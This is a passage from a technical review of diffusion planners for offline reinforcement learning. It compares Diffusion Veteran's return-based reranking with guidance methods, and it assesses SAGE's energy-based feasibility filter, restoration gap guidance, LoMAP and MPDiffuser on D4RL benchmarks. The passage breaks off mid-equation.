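Reranking came first everywhere except in Kitchen, where classifier-free guidance was 4.8 points ahead. That lead depends on the stride, since both methods averaged 83.8 at a stride of 4, the setting Diffusion Veteran uses in Kitchen.

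Lu and colleagues call the two kinds of guidance comparable, which is fair overall, but their scores differ widely on individual tasks. Classifier-free guidance scored 26 points higher in Kitchen, while gradient guidance scored 14 points higher in AntMaze and 34 points higher in Maze2D. Outside Maze2D, gradient guidance scored about the same as no guidance.

Lu and colleagues tuned the guidance scale for each task, and for classifier-free guidance also the target return. This favoured the guided methods, since reranking had no task-specific setting at sampling time. But the tuning also favoured reranking, because they first searched for the best complete design, which used reranking, and then changed one component at a time. The other components therefore suited reranking, and trying other strides only partly corrects for that.

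The reported errors also understate the real uncertainty because they cover variation between test episodes but not between training runs. In the large ball maze, classifier-free guidance scored 15.1, 29.6, 174.6 and 42.0 at strides of 1, 5, 15 and 25. These scores are so erratic that I would not rely much on the method's exact Maze2D average, though reranking's lead there is large at every stride.

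Ajay and colleagues had given two reasons to expect classifier-free guidance to beat guidance by a value function. First, classifier-free guidance trains the diffusion model with the condition as an input, whereas a separately guided model is subject to the condition only during sampling. Second, a value function learned offline can overestimate the value of unfamiliar actions and steer the sampler toward them. They also cited experience with image generators, where classifier-free guidance usually works better.

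The Kitchen and Adroit results agree with that prediction, but the results from both sets of mazes contradict it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the fixed target return, which goes out of date during an episode. An image generator doesn't have this problem because its caption stays correct throughout denoising.

The second reason is also weaker against reranking than against gradient guidance. Diffusion Veteran's return model learns from observed returns rather than its own estimates, so errors don't spread from one state to another as they do in value learning. The model can still overrate a plan, but it only scores plans that the planner generated without its guidance.

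### Does the quality of the data decide?

To explain why reranking lost in Kitchen, Lu and colleagues propose that it beats guidance when the data contain many near-optimal trajectories. This is plausible because fifty samples are plenty if good plans are common, but if they are rare, the planner has to shift its sampling toward them.

The evidence is a histogram of the discounted future return at each data point. Maze2D and AntMaze have many points near the top of the range, while most Kitchen points are well below it. But Lu and colleagues left out the failed AntMaze trajectories because their values are all zero, and those failures would make good plans rarer. In a maze, a state next to the goal also has a high value even if the agent took a bad route there, so the histogram partly measures the agent's position rather than how well it behaved.

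Three families of tasks also differ in much more than data quality. A better test would keep the task fixed and change the recordings. Two of the existing results come close to this:

- In Kitchen, only the "partial" data include recordings of the whole task, so the hypothesis predicts a larger advantage for guidance on the mixed data. With each method at its best average stride, classifier-free guidance led by 5.0 points on the mixed data and 4.6 on the partial data, which is practically no difference.
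- In Adroit, each task has an "expert" dataset and a weaker "cloned" one, half of which comes from a policy that imitates human demonstrations. Averaged over the four tasks, reranking beat classifier-free guidance by 3.8 points on expert data and trailed by 0.2 on cloned data. This is the predicted pattern, but it depends on a single task, hammering a nail. Without it, classifier-free guidance would be ahead on the expert data too.

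The hypothesis is reasonable but still largely untested. Testing it would require a series of datasets with different proportions of good trajectories, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, to show where guidance starts to outperform reranking.

### How much of the improvement comes from reranking

Diffusion Veteran's published scores are far above those of the earlier planners.

| Planner | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
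|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 54.1 | 13.3 | 119.5 |
| Decision Diffuser | 65.8 | 3.0 | not listed |
| Diffusion Veteran | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |

Lu and colleagues ran only the last row and took the others from the literature. The AntMaze and Kitchen figures for the two older planners match those in *CleanDiffuser* (2024), a library that re-implements many diffusion methods. Its developers reused the original papers' settings where possible and tested on 150 episodes, so the older planners were tuned far less than Diffusion Veteran. On Adroit, Lu and colleagues tuned Decision Diffuser over 35 configurations per task, and it averaged 71.2, compared with 69.5 for Diffusion Veteran.

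The AntMaze gap looks smaller when the comparison includes Hierarchical Diffuser, which plans at two timescales and uses gradient guidance. It scored 83.6 and 88.7 on the two AntMaze datasets for which its results are listed, against 80.0 and 87.4 for Diffusion Veteran.

Changing one part of Diffusion Veteran at a time gives a better idea of what reranking contributes.

| Version | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
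|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |
| No reranking | 52.0 | 68.3 | 37.2 |
| Older network (U-Net) instead of a transformer | 24.6 | 75.9 | 155.2 |
| Stride of 1 | 77.5 | 57.8 | 142.4 |
| Actions generated with the states, no inverse dynamics | 48.9 | 11.3 | 168.4 |

In AntMaze, reranking accounts for 15 points. The planner scored 68.3 without it, already far above the published scores of Diffuser and Decision Diffuser. The longer stride adds 25 points and the inverse dynamics model 72, so most of the leap from 13.3 to 83.2 has little to do with how the planner selects its plans. (The contributions depend on each other and don't add up to the total.)

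In the Maze2D data, by contrast, the ball travels between random goals, so an unguided planner has no information about which goal is rewarded. Only the return model supplies that information, and without reranking the score falls by 126 points. Diffuser instead supplied it by writing the goal into the plan.

The transformer matters most in Kitchen, but that result looks suspicious. The U-Net's score of 24.6 is below the 40.7 listed for plain imitation and less than half the published score of Diffuser, which also uses a U-Net, so the U-Net in this test may have trained badly. On Adroit, small U-Nets scored about zero, while one with 63 million parameters reached 67.8, close to the 69.5 of a transformer with 2.6 million.

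*RAPiD* (2026) reports a much larger effect of reranking in AntMaze, for a fast planner that needs only two denoising steps. Averaged over four datasets, acting on one sample scored 3.9, picking one of 32 at random scored 4.3, and using the return model to pick scored 65.5, so nearly all of the gain came from the ranking. Reranking may have added only 15 points for Diffusion Veteran because its first plan usually succeeded, whereas RAPiD's almost never did and left more room for improvement.

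### Planners and single-action policies

In locomotion, Diffusion Veteran averaged 83.5, behind several single-action diffusion policies. The best of them, Diffusion-QL, trains its policy to imitate the recordings and to choose actions with a high learned value. It averaged 87.9 in its original paper and 89.1 in a later re-run.

Lu and colleagues attribute this to the tasks. A running robot earns reward for speed at every step and has little need to look far ahead. In Kitchen and the mazes, reward comes only after a long sequence of correct actions, so it is harder for a policy to learn which early actions were worthwhile.

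The planner's advantage on those tasks is less certain than it appears from the headline scores. It beat the re-run of Diffusion-QL by 2.7 points in AntMaze, 3.8 in Maze2D and 23.5 in Kitchen. Ki and colleagues then re-implemented Diffusion Veteran because the original took so long to train.

| System | Locomotion | Kitchen | AntMaze | Maze2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-QL, re-run | 89.1 | 60.3 | 80.5 | 159.8 |
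| Diffusion Veteran, original | 83.5 | 83.8 | 83.2 | 163.6 |
| Diffusion Veteran, re-implemented | 83.0 | 74.8 | 79.9 | 158.5 |

The new version lost 9 points in Kitchen and fell slightly behind Diffusion-QL in both sets of mazes. Kitchen is the only benchmark where planning has a clear lead regardless of implementation.

Diffusion policies can use reranking too. IDQL samples many single actions and selects among them with a learned value function. With 256 candidates, it averaged 71.0 on Adroit, slightly more than Diffusion Veteran did with 50 plans. *DPDP* (2026) tests selecting both plans and actions. After the planner chooses a plan, an inverse dynamics model proposes actions, which are then ranked.

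### The cost of fifty plans

With 50 candidates and 20 denoising steps, every action requires the equivalent of 1,000 passes through the planning network, compared with 20 for a single plan. The candidates don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can denoise them together, but this doesn't reduce the total computation.

Lu, Shen and colleagues measured how many actions per second several systems could choose on a laptop's main processor.

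| System | Locomotion | Kitchen | AntMaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Diffusion Veteran | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Decision Diffuser | 16.7 | 27.1 | 11.8 |
| Diffusion-QL | 197.2 | 146.0 | 198.6 |

Diffusion Veteran chooses 0.7 actions per second in AntMaze, so 100 steps take well over two minutes. It is particularly slow there partly because its transformer has eight blocks instead of the two it uses elsewhere. Diffuser was slower still. Diffusion Veteran remained much slower than policies on a server with a high-end graphics processor. Running 20 copies of AntMaze at once, the server completed 1.0 round of decisions per second with Diffusion Veteran and 100.1 with Diffusion-QL.

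One way to avoid the computation of sampling many plans is to plan only during training. Lu, Shen and colleagues trained a fast policy to imitate Diffusion Veteran in Maze2D. The policy averaged 164.5, about the same as the planner, and chose more than 1,500 actions per second on the laptop. Ki and colleagues keep the planner but learn which starting noise leads to high-return plans, so the planner needs to sample only one plan.

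## SAGE: reranking by feasibility as well as return

Diffusion Veteran executes the plan with the highest predicted return, so it relies on its return model both to find good plans and to reject impossible ones. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate score for feasibility. (Yuan Lu, the lead author, is not the Lu of the Diffusion Veteran study, though Han worked on both.) The method, SAGE, changes only how a plan is chosen from the finished candidates and leaves the planner and return model as they are.

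### Why larger pools favour overrated plans

Suppose one plan in 200 is impossible but has a higher predicted return than any feasible plan. A set of 50 candidates then has a 22% chance of containing at least one such plan, and a set of 500 has a 92% chance. An episode in the large ball maze lasts 800 steps, with a fresh set of candidates at each step, so even with 50 candidates the planner would choose an impossible plan about 180 times per episode.

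That example assumes the impossible plan always wins. More realistically, the scores overlap. Suppose the predicted returns of feasible plans average 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and those of impossible plans average 8 with a standard deviation of 3. A typical impossible plan then scores lower than a typical feasible one, but the very highest scores still tend to belong to impossible plans because their scores vary more. If one plan in 200 is impossible, the planner picks an impossible plan about 2% of the time from 50 candidates, 11% from 500 and 50% from 5,000.

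*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses reranking as this kind of contest between the upper tails of the score distributions for correct and incorrect answers. Depending on the tails, drawing more samples can keep improving results or start to make them worse. With bell-shaped scores, more samples become harmful when the incorrect answers' scores vary widely.

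Reranking also inflates the chosen plan's predicted return, even when every candidate is feasible. *Valuing Winners* (2026) credits Smith and Winkler (2006) with describing this effect, the optimizer's curse. If all the plans are equally good and the return model's errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the agent will earn less than the model predicted, by an average of 11 points with 50 candidates and 15 with 500.

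The same problem occurs in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimising too hard against a learned reward model, either by further training or by picking the best of many samples, eventually hurts performance on the true objective. *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) recommends using more computation for a better evaluator, which can more than make up for having fewer candidates.

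Yuan Lu and colleagues deliberately provoked the failure in diffusion planners by drawing 500 candidate plans per decision in Maze2D, ten times the usual number. Reranking by return alone selected some plans that crossed walls or left the maze. With SAGE, the selected plans stayed in the corridors and still took a variety of routes. The evidence is an illustrative picture of 100 trajectories, without scores or a count of the bad plans. It confirms that the return model overrates some impossible plans, as Ki and colleagues had also found in the large ball maze, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how much it reduces reward.

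### Learning what usually happens next

SAGE is trained on the same recordings as the planner, but it doesn't use their rewards. It also needs no map of the walls and no examples of bad plans. Training has two stages of 200,000 steps each.

The first stage trains an encoder, a network that turns each state into a list of 256 numbers called a latent. The training method is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latents of missing or future data instead of the data themselves:

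1. Take 16 consecutive recorded states and blank out 30% of the state features and 10% of the time steps at random.
2. Encode what remains, and have a small transformer predict the latents of states one to five steps after the window.
3. Compare the predictions with the latents that a slowly updated copy of the encoder gives for the real future states, and adjust the encoder and the transformer to shrink the squared error.

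If the encoder gave every state the same latent, prediction would be trivial. Additional loss terms prevent this by requiring each of the latent's 256 numbers to vary across states and discouraging duplication among them.

In the second stage the encoder stays fixed, and another transformer, $f_\eta$, learns to predict the next latent from the latents and actions so far. It trains on predictions one step ahead and on chains of four predictions. Since a robot's next state usually resembles its current one, the network could predict fairly accurately without using the action. To discourage this, training also gives it actions from other recordings and penalises it if its predictions remain accurate. That penalty was active only in the first ten training steps, by which point the network was using the actions.

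### The energy and the choice of plan

For a candidate plan with latents $z_0, z_1, \dots$ and actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, the energy is the average prediction error over the first $K$ transitions:

$$E(\tau) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\lVert f_\eta(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\rVert_1.$$

The double bars with subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. In the main experiments $K$ is 10, so the energy covers about a third of a 32-state plan. If the planner generates only states, the inverse dynamics model supplies the actions, and the energy checks whether those actions would produce the planned states. Suppose the plan puts the ball on the far side of a wall one step from now. The inverse dynamics model outputs a push toward the wall, but $f_\eta$ predicts that the ball will still be on the near side, and the mismatch raises the energy.

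SAGE then chooses in two steps. It discards the 20% of candidates with the highest energy, which leaves 40 plans out of 50. Among the remaining set $\mathcal{I}$, it picks

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau \in \mathcal{I}}\;\left[J(\tau) - \lambda E(\tau)\right],$$

where $J$ is the predicted return and $\lambda = 0.1$.

The filter removes badly infeasible plans, and the penalty helps choose among those that remain. Suppose one of five candidates goes through a wall and has a predicted return of 9 and an energy of 4. The best two feasible plans have predicted returns of 6.00 and 5.98 and energies of 0.6 and 0.2. With the penalty alone, the wall plan would still win with a score of 8.6, but the filter removes it. The penalty then puts the second feasible plan, which is more predictable, ahead of the first by 5.96 to 5.94. Yuan Lu and colleagues chose $\lambda$ to make the penalty a modest correction,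 so protection against badly overrated plans comes mostly from the filter.

Other planners define feasibility more directly. *Shortcut Trajectory Planning for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds a correction to the return model's ranking so that the planner does not choose a plan whose states overlap a wall. That works in a maze, but a similar rule is hard to write for a robot arm reaching for a kettle.

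### Does high energy mean that a plan is impossible?

Yuan Lu and colleagues tested the energy by shuffling the actions within a short window of recorded episodes. The states and actions all still came from the recordings, but inside the window the actions no longer matched the states. The energy rose sharply in that window and stayed low elsewhere.

They summarised the result with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen corrupted step has a higher energy than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was 0.98 in both locomotion and Kitchen, 0.99 in Maze2D and 0.94 in AntMaze.

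A second experiment tested whether SAGE needs such an elaborate predictor. Each method had to distinguish recorded transitions from ones whose action came from another transition. The alternatives were a linear model (ridge regression) and a small neural network, both predicting states directly, and a linear model applied to the output of an untrained encoder. The table shows each method's AUROC.

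| Tasks | Linear model | Neural network | Untrained encoder | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | 0.883 | 0.927 | 0.825 | 0.980 |
| Maze2D | 0.991 | 0.983 | 0.818 | 0.993 |
| Kitchen | 0.834 | 0.646 | 0.542 | 0.987 |
| AntMaze | 0.825 | 0.805 | 0.702 | 0.940 |

In Maze2D the linear model did practically as well as SAGE, presumably because a rolling ball's motion is close to linear away from the walls. The learned latents helped most in Kitchen. The comparison covered only detection, and nobody ran the planner with the linear model as its filter, so we don't know how much of SAGE's benefit a much simpler model would provide.

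If an AUROC of 0.94 carried over to whole plans, and the energies of feasible and impossible plans followed bell curves of equal width, discarding the 20% of plans with the highest energy would remove about 91% of the impossible ones. In the one-in-200 example, the chance that an overrated impossible plan remains in the pool would fall from 22% to 2% with 50 candidates, and from 92% to 20% with 500. The filter therefore greatly reduces the problem, but a large enough pool will eventually contain an impossible plan that both models misjudge.

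The AUROC may not carry over to generated plans. Unlike a real recording with the wrong actions, a generated plan through a wall may contain states unlike those in the encoder's training data. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) makes a related point that, for planners that predict latents, accurate prediction of recorded futures does not guarantee correct comparisons between alternative action sequences from the same state. Its experiments repeatedly restore a simulator to one state and run a different action sequence each time. The same design could test SAGE by executing each candidate's first ten actions and checking whether the plans with high energy are the ones the agent fails to follow.

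### Results on 18 tasks

The main comparison is between SAGE and a re-run of Diffusion Veteran with the same planner and return model. Each method sampled 50 candidate plans per decision and was evaluated on 500 episodes per task. The last column gives the originally published scores for Diffusion Veteran.

| Tasks | Diffusion Veteran, re-run | SAGE | Gain (95% interval) | Diffusion Veteran, published |
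|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion (9) | 82.9 | 84.4 | 1.59 (1.16 to 2.02) | 83.5 |
| Kitchen (2) | 81.8 | 85.6 | 3.75 (3.21 to 4.29) | 83.8 |
| AntMaze (4) | 81.6 | 84.5 | 2.90 (0.46 to 5.34) | 83.2 |
| Maze2D (3) | 161.6 | 163.1 | 1.47 (−0.54 to 3.47) | 163.6 |
| All 18 | 95.59 | 97.69 | 2.10 (1.42 to 2.78) | |

SAGE's mean was higher on all 18 tasks, though often by less than a point. Nearly all of the Kitchen gain came from the "partial" recordings, where the score rose from 90.0 to 96.6, or from 3.60 to 3.86 completed subtasks out of four. On the "mixed" recordings it rose only from 73.6 to 74.5. The largest AntMaze gain was on one of the two large-maze datasets, where the score rose from 76.4 to 82.1. On the other, it rose by one point.

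The intervals cover variation between evaluation episodes but not between training runs. Both methods use the same trained networks, so only the selection rule differs. But another training run might produce a planner that generates more or fewer impossible plans, which could change the gain. Diffusion Veteran's Kitchen average has varied by 9 points between implementations, much more than SAGE's improvement of 3.75. SAGE's average lead over the 18 tasks would shrink from 2.1 points to about 0.9 if it were compared with the published scores, and it would be slightly behind in Maze2D.

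The spacing of planned states in AntMaze is also unclear. The listed configuration puts them one time step apart, but Diffusion Veteran had done far worse in AntMaze with that spacing than with states 25 steps apart. The re-run's 81.6 therefore suggests that the AntMaze planner used the longer spacing. However, a predictor of single-step transitions cannot directly judge a 25-step jump.

SAGE shows no significant gain in Maze2D, which is odd because the picture of plans through walls comes from that setting. Yuan Lu and colleagues attribute this to scores in the two smaller mazes already being near the maximum. That may be part of the reason, but the single-action policy Diffusion-QL scored 140.6 in the smallest maze against SAGE's 137.9, so there was still some room to improve. The benchmark also used 50 candidates instead of 500, so overrated plans through walls may have been too rare to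 lower the scores much. Running it with 500 candidates, with and without SAGE, would show whether the filter prevents a real loss of reward.

SAGE also scored higher on average than restoration gap guidance and LoMAP, two methods that correct plans during sampling. But both were built on Diffuser, a weaker base planner, so the comparison is not a fair test of whether selecting plans works better than correcting them. In locomotion, Diffusion-QL scored higher than all these planners.

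SAGE adds relatively little computation because denoising takes up most of the time. In Kitchen, Yuan Lu and colleagues measured 243 milliseconds per round of decisions without SAGE and 260 with it, an increase of 6.8%. The increase was 4.2% in AntMaze, 5.4% in Maze2D and 8.8% in HalfCheetah.

### Prefix length, keep rate and penalty

SAGE has three settings at planning time: the number of transitions $K$, the share of plans it keeps and the penalty weight $\lambda$. Yuan Lu and colleagues fixed all three without looking at evaluation scores and used the same values for every task. This makes the results more convincing than if they had tuned each task separately. They then varied one setting at a time.

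Scores usually rose as $K$ went from very short to moderate lengths, but could fall from about 20 onwards. One reason is that the energy averages errors over the prefix, so a longer prefix dilutes a brief violation. If ordinary transitions have an error of 0.1 and one impossible transition has an error of 1.1, the energy is 0.3 over five transitions, 0.2 over ten and 0.15 over twenty. Scoring each plan by its worst transition would avoid the dilution, but would be more sensitive to a single bad prediction.

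Keeping too few plans discarded good ones, while keeping all of them moved the method back toward ranking by return. A large $\lambda$ made the planner choose plans that were easy to predict over plans that earned more. For example, a robot that hardly moves is easy to predict.

The best keep rate must also depend on how many plans are impossible. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) measured the share of plans that avoided walls in a giant AntMaze. For CompDiffuser, which joins short overlapping plans, the share ranged from 15% to 60% across five tasks. Even at 60%, a pool of 50 would contain about 20 impossible plans, and discarding ten would leave at least ten of them. The small penalty would then have to keep SAGE from choosing any overrated plan among those. Filtering also cannot repair plans, so if all the candidates are bad, SAGE executes a bad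 one.

The pool of samples need not be huge if the planner often succeeds. *Diffusion-based Planning with Learned Viability Filters* (2025) uses a different learned filter for movement tasks with platforms, obstacles and hurdles. With only a few samples, the filter had too little to choose from and did no better than the planner alone. Success rose as the number of samples increased to about 50, then levelled off.

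### Errors that the energy misses

An impossible transition after the tenth step does not affect the energy. Replanning helps, because the crossing enters the first ten steps as the agent nears the wall. By then, though, the agent may have walked a long way toward a shortcut that does not exist. If it turns back, the same shortcut may rank first again once the wall is more than ten steps away, so the agent could go back and forth.

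The opposite error is to reject a transition that is possible but rare. The predictor was trained on few such transitions, so its error is high for them too, and the energy does not distinguish impossible transitions from unfamiliar ones. This matters most when the best behaviour is uncommon. If 5% of the sampled plans use an unusual but excellent manoeuvre, about two or three of 50 candidates will contain it. If those candidates also have the highest energies, the filter will discard them, however high their predicted returns.

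Chance events make the distinction even less clear. In the earlier gamble, which pays 10 one time in ten, a predictor trained on absolute error would tend to predict the common outcome, a loss. Plans in which the gamble wins would then have high energy, and the filter might remove them, which would happen to leave the safe action as the best choice. If the gamble paid off six times in ten, the predictor would tend to predict the win and the filter would tend to remove the losing plans, making the gamble look safer than it is. The D4RL tasks have too little randomness to test either case.

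Finally, a plan can be feasible at every step and still have an overrated return. A plan that runs smoothly into a dead end has low energy, so if the return model scores it highly, SAGE will probably choose it. Correcting this requires some measure of doubt about the return itself. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, use one for single actions. They train several value networks $Q_i$ and rank each candidate action $a$ by

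$$\operatorname{mean}_i Q_i(s,a) - \lambda\,\operatorname{std}_i Q_i(s,a) + w\,u(a).$$

The second term lowers the score of an action on which the networks disagree. The last term rewards actions that are common in the recordings. In this term, $u(a)$ is the action's log-probability under a separate model of the behaviour policy, measured in standard deviations from the average of the current candidates. Wang and colleagues keep that model separate from the one that proposes actions, since otherwise the same model would be scoring its own proposals. They use 1,024 candidates per decision. A planner could combine several return models with SAGE's energy in the same way, but it would still miss errors that all the return models share.

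## Restoration gap, LoMAP and MPDiffuser: correcting plans while they are being sampled

SAGE can reject an impossible plan but can't repair it. Other methods correct plans during denoising, moving them back toward plans the agent can carry out.

### The restoration gap

A diffusion model learns to restore corrupted trajectories. Lee, Kim and Choi (2023), in *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis*, turned this ability into a test of finished plans. They add noise to a plan, let the same model denoise it and measure how far it has moved. A plan that resembles the recordings should come back almost unchanged. If the plan cuts through a wall, the model will probably reroute it, and the restored version will lie far from the original. The restoration gap is the average distance between the two:

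$$G(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\,\lVert \tau - \mathrm{restore}_\theta(\tau + \sigma\epsilon)\rVert_2\,\right].$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise, and $\mathrm{restore}_\theta$ runs the usual denoising process from that level. Lee and colleagues average over 5 to 64 noisy copies, depending on the task, and add noise up to 90% of the way to the highest level.

A plan counts as infeasible if its gap exceeds a threshold $b$. This test can go wrong by rejecting a feasible plan or accepting an infeasible one, and Lee and colleagues give conditions under which each error has a probability of at most $2\delta$. The conditions concern the score, a vector that points toward more probable plans and that the diffusion network estimates. The score's length must be at most $C$ for every feasible plan and at least $C + \Delta$ for every infeasible one. For a plan made up of $d$ numbers, the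 guarantee requires

$$\Delta \ge \frac{2(\sqrt{d} + A)}{\sigma}, \qquad A = \sqrt{d + 2\sqrt{d\ln(1/\delta)} + 2\ln(1/\delta)},$$

and the threshold is $b = \sigma(C\sigma + \sqrt{d} + A)$.

This is a strong assumption. A 384-step plan in the large ball maze has 2,304 numbers, so with $\delta = 0.01$ the two kinds of plan must differ by about $196/\sigma$, while the score of an ordinary plan with noise $\sigma$ added has a length of only about $48/\sigma$. The theorem also assumes that the network already separates feasible from infeasible plans, which is most of what the test has to establish.

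The experimental evidence is more persuasive. In the large ball maze, plans that crossed walls had clearly larger restoration gaps than plans that did not. The gap separated the two groups better than two measures of closeness to the recorded data and a discriminator, which is a network trained to tell real trajectories from generated ones.

But a large gap can also mean that a plan is merely unusual. Heavy noise hides which route a plan follows, and the model then tends to restore the common one. With 900 recorded detours and 100 corridor trips, a corridor plan could easily be restored as a detour. The corridor plan would then have a large gap even though it is feasible and has the highest return.

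### Guidance by a gap predictor

Measuring the gap takes many extra denoising runs, which is too slow to do at every step. Lee and colleagues therefore train a second network, the gap predictor $G_\psi$, to estimate it from a noisy plan. The sampler then follows

$$\nabla J(\tau^i) - \beta\,\nabla G_\psi(\tau^i, i),$$

where the first term is Diffuser's gradient guidance and $\beta$ weights the correction.

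Gradient guidance can exploit the gap predictor's errors, just as it can exploit a return model's. To limit this, Lee and colleagues compute how much each transition contributes to the predicted gap and penalise plans in which these contributions vary sharply. They reason that a high gap normally comes from a run of transitions, so a single extreme contribution is suspect. Performance fell when they increased the planning budget, but adding the penalty prevented this.

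In the 2023 results, gap guidance raised Diffuser's score on the large ball maze from 123.5 to 135.4, and adding the penalty raised it to 143.9. Scores on the two smaller mazes, where infeasible plans are less common, rose by at most 2.3 points. Diffuser has no return model in these mazes, so the improvement presumably reflects more feasible plans. On the block-stacking tasks, the average score rose from 48.8 to 58.2 with gap guidance, and to 61.0 with the penalty added.

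In locomotion, gap guidance averaged 81.2, compared with 75.3 for Diffuser in the same table. It scored slightly lower than Diffuser on four of the nine datasets, and most of the gain came from Hopper medium and Walker2d medium-replay. Janner and colleagues reported a higher average of 77.5 for Diffuser, which would reduce the gain from 5.9 points to 3.7. Lee and colleagues chose the guidance settings by running 10 to 15 test episodes for each combination, which an agent limited to recorded data could not do.

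### LoMAP: why guidance leaves the data

In *Local Manifold Approximation and Projection for Manifold-Aware Diffusion Planning*, two of these researchers, Lee and Choi (2025), later attributed the infeasible plans to inaccurate guidance. Diffuser's return model learns by ordinary regression, so at high noise levels its gradient differs from the correct one. Each guided step can then move the plan a little further from where recorded trajectories with the same amount of noise would lie. The diffusion network was trained on few such inputs, so its later corrections become less reliable.

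Their theorem concerns the size of the guidance error. With $J_i$ the exact guidance function and $J_i^{\text{reg}}$ the one learned by regression, it states that for some noisy plan $\tau^i$

$$\lVert \nabla J_i(\tau^i) - \nabla J_i^{\text{reg}}(\tau^i) \rVert \ge \frac{c\,\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_i}},$$

where $c$ does not depend on the number of dimensions $d$. A plan four times as long would therefore have twice the lower bound, which would explain why guidance fails in long tasks. But the theorem says only that some noisy plan has an error this large. It doesn't say that a typical one does.

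The proof also has a weak step. It uses the length of a single noise vector, about $\sqrt{d}$, but the error is a weighted average over many noise vectors that point in different directions, so most of that length cancels. For Gaussian noise, which the proof assumes, the average can't be longer than the root-mean-square size of the return term that weights it. The error therefore grows with $\sqrt{d}$ only if that term grows as well. This may happen in long tasks, but the theorem doesn't assume it. The basic point that regression gives the wrong gradient doesn't depend on this argument.

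Gradients that keep a robot away from obstacles can cause the same failure as return gradients. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) describes how a plan can avoid every obstacle and still require motions the robot cannot make if these gradients are too strong.

### LoMAP: projection onto nearby recordings

LoMAP adds a correction after a guided denoising step and needs no training:

1. Estimate the clean plan from the current noisy one.
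2. Find the $k$ recorded trajectories most similar to that estimate, with $k$ set to 5, 10 or 20.
3. Add noise to these neighbours until they match the current noise level.
4. Use principal component analysis to find the directions that account for 99% of the variation among them, and collect these directions in a matrix $U$.
5. Replace the noisy plan with its projection, $\tau^{i-1} \leftarrow UU^\top \tau^{i-1}$.

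The projected plan is a weighted sum of at most 20 noisy recordings, so the projection removes any part of the guidance that points away from all of them. But a weighted sum of feasible trajectories can be infeasible, as the average of a corridor route and a detour showed. The method therefore depends on finding neighbours that all follow the same route.

Lee and Choi drew random starts and goals in the large ball maze and counted the pairs for which at least one sampled plan crossed a wall.

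| Plans per pair | Diffuser | Diffuser with LoMAP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 35% |
| 20 | 62% | 35% |
| 30 | 66% | 38% |

LoMAP's failures seem to be concentrated in particular pairs. If every pair had the same risk, a failure rate of 35% with 10 plans would imply about 73% with 30, but the observed figure is 38%. LoMAP still produces wall crossings for roughly a third of the pairs, perhaps because it finds the wrong neighbours there, but it almost always works for the rest. In the same experiment, a method guided by the actual wall positions failed on 61% of pairs with 30 plans, so including the true constraint in the guidance did not ensure that plans satisfied it.

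Lee and Choi report that plans from restoration gap guidance also bunched on fewer routes, while LoMAP's plans remained varied. This fits the suspicion that the restoration gap penalises rare routes.

The maze scores need more care. The next table adds Diffuser's scores from the restoration gap study, which re-ran it.

| Maze | Diffuser, original | Diffuser, re-run | Gap guidance with penalty | LoMAP |
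|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 113.9 | 108.6 | 109.5 | 126.0 |
| Medium | 121.5 | 129.8 | 132.1 | 131.0 |
| Large | 123.0 | 123.5 | 143.9 | 151.9 |

LoMAP's improvement in the medium maze almost disappears when compared with the re-run. In the large maze, Lee and Choi list a plan length of 256 steps, whereas Diffuser used 384. Both plans end at the goal, so the shorter one gets the ball there by step 256 of an 800-step episode, leaving at least 544 rewarded steps instead of 416. That difference alone could account for much of the 29-point gain. The comparison is cleaner in the small maze, where the plans have the same length, though LoMAP used twice as many denoising steps.

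On the locomotion datasets, LoMAP raised Diffuser's average from 77.5 to 82.8, and Hopper medium accounted for 19.4 of the 47.6 points gained across them. In AntMaze, Diffuser's average rose from 13.3 to 34.2. LoMAP did best with Hierarchical Diffuser, in which one diffusion model proposes subgoals 15 steps apart and another plans the motion between them. Correcting only the subgoals raised the average from 55.3 to 86.7. But the uncorrected planner's scores ranged from 42.0 to 78.7, below both published scores that the Diffusion Veteran study lists for it (83.6 and 88.7), so part of the gain may come from a weak baseline.

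LoMAP keeps plans close to the recordings by design, which Lee and Choi acknowledge may limit new behaviour. *Trajectory-Optimization Proximal Guidance for ADMM-Decoupled Motion Planning Diffusion* (2026) measured feasibility and closeness to the learned distribution separately, and the two did not always improve together. Its method did best on both measures in four of six motion-planning tasks. In a warehouse task, its plans were more feasible but further from the distribution, while in a simple two-dimensional task they were closer to the distribution but less feasible.

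### MPDiffuser: a planner and a dynamics model take turns

Balim, Li and Du (2026), in *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making*, give the job of checking physics to a second diffusion model. Their system, MPDiffuser, has a planner that generates states and actions together. A dynamics model learns to denoise only the states, with the noisy actions as an input. Both receive the target return and use classifier-free guidance. At each noise level, the sampler does two things:

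1. The dynamics model denoises the states so that they fit the current actions.
2. The planner denoises the states and actions together, which brings the plan back toward the target.

An optional ranker then scores several finished plans with a learned reward model and picks the best. This is reranking as in Diffusion Veteran, applied to corrected plans.

The alternation is meant to approximate sampling from

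$$q(\tau) \propto p_{\text{planner}}(\tau)\; p_{\text{dynamics}}(\tau)^{\lambda},$$

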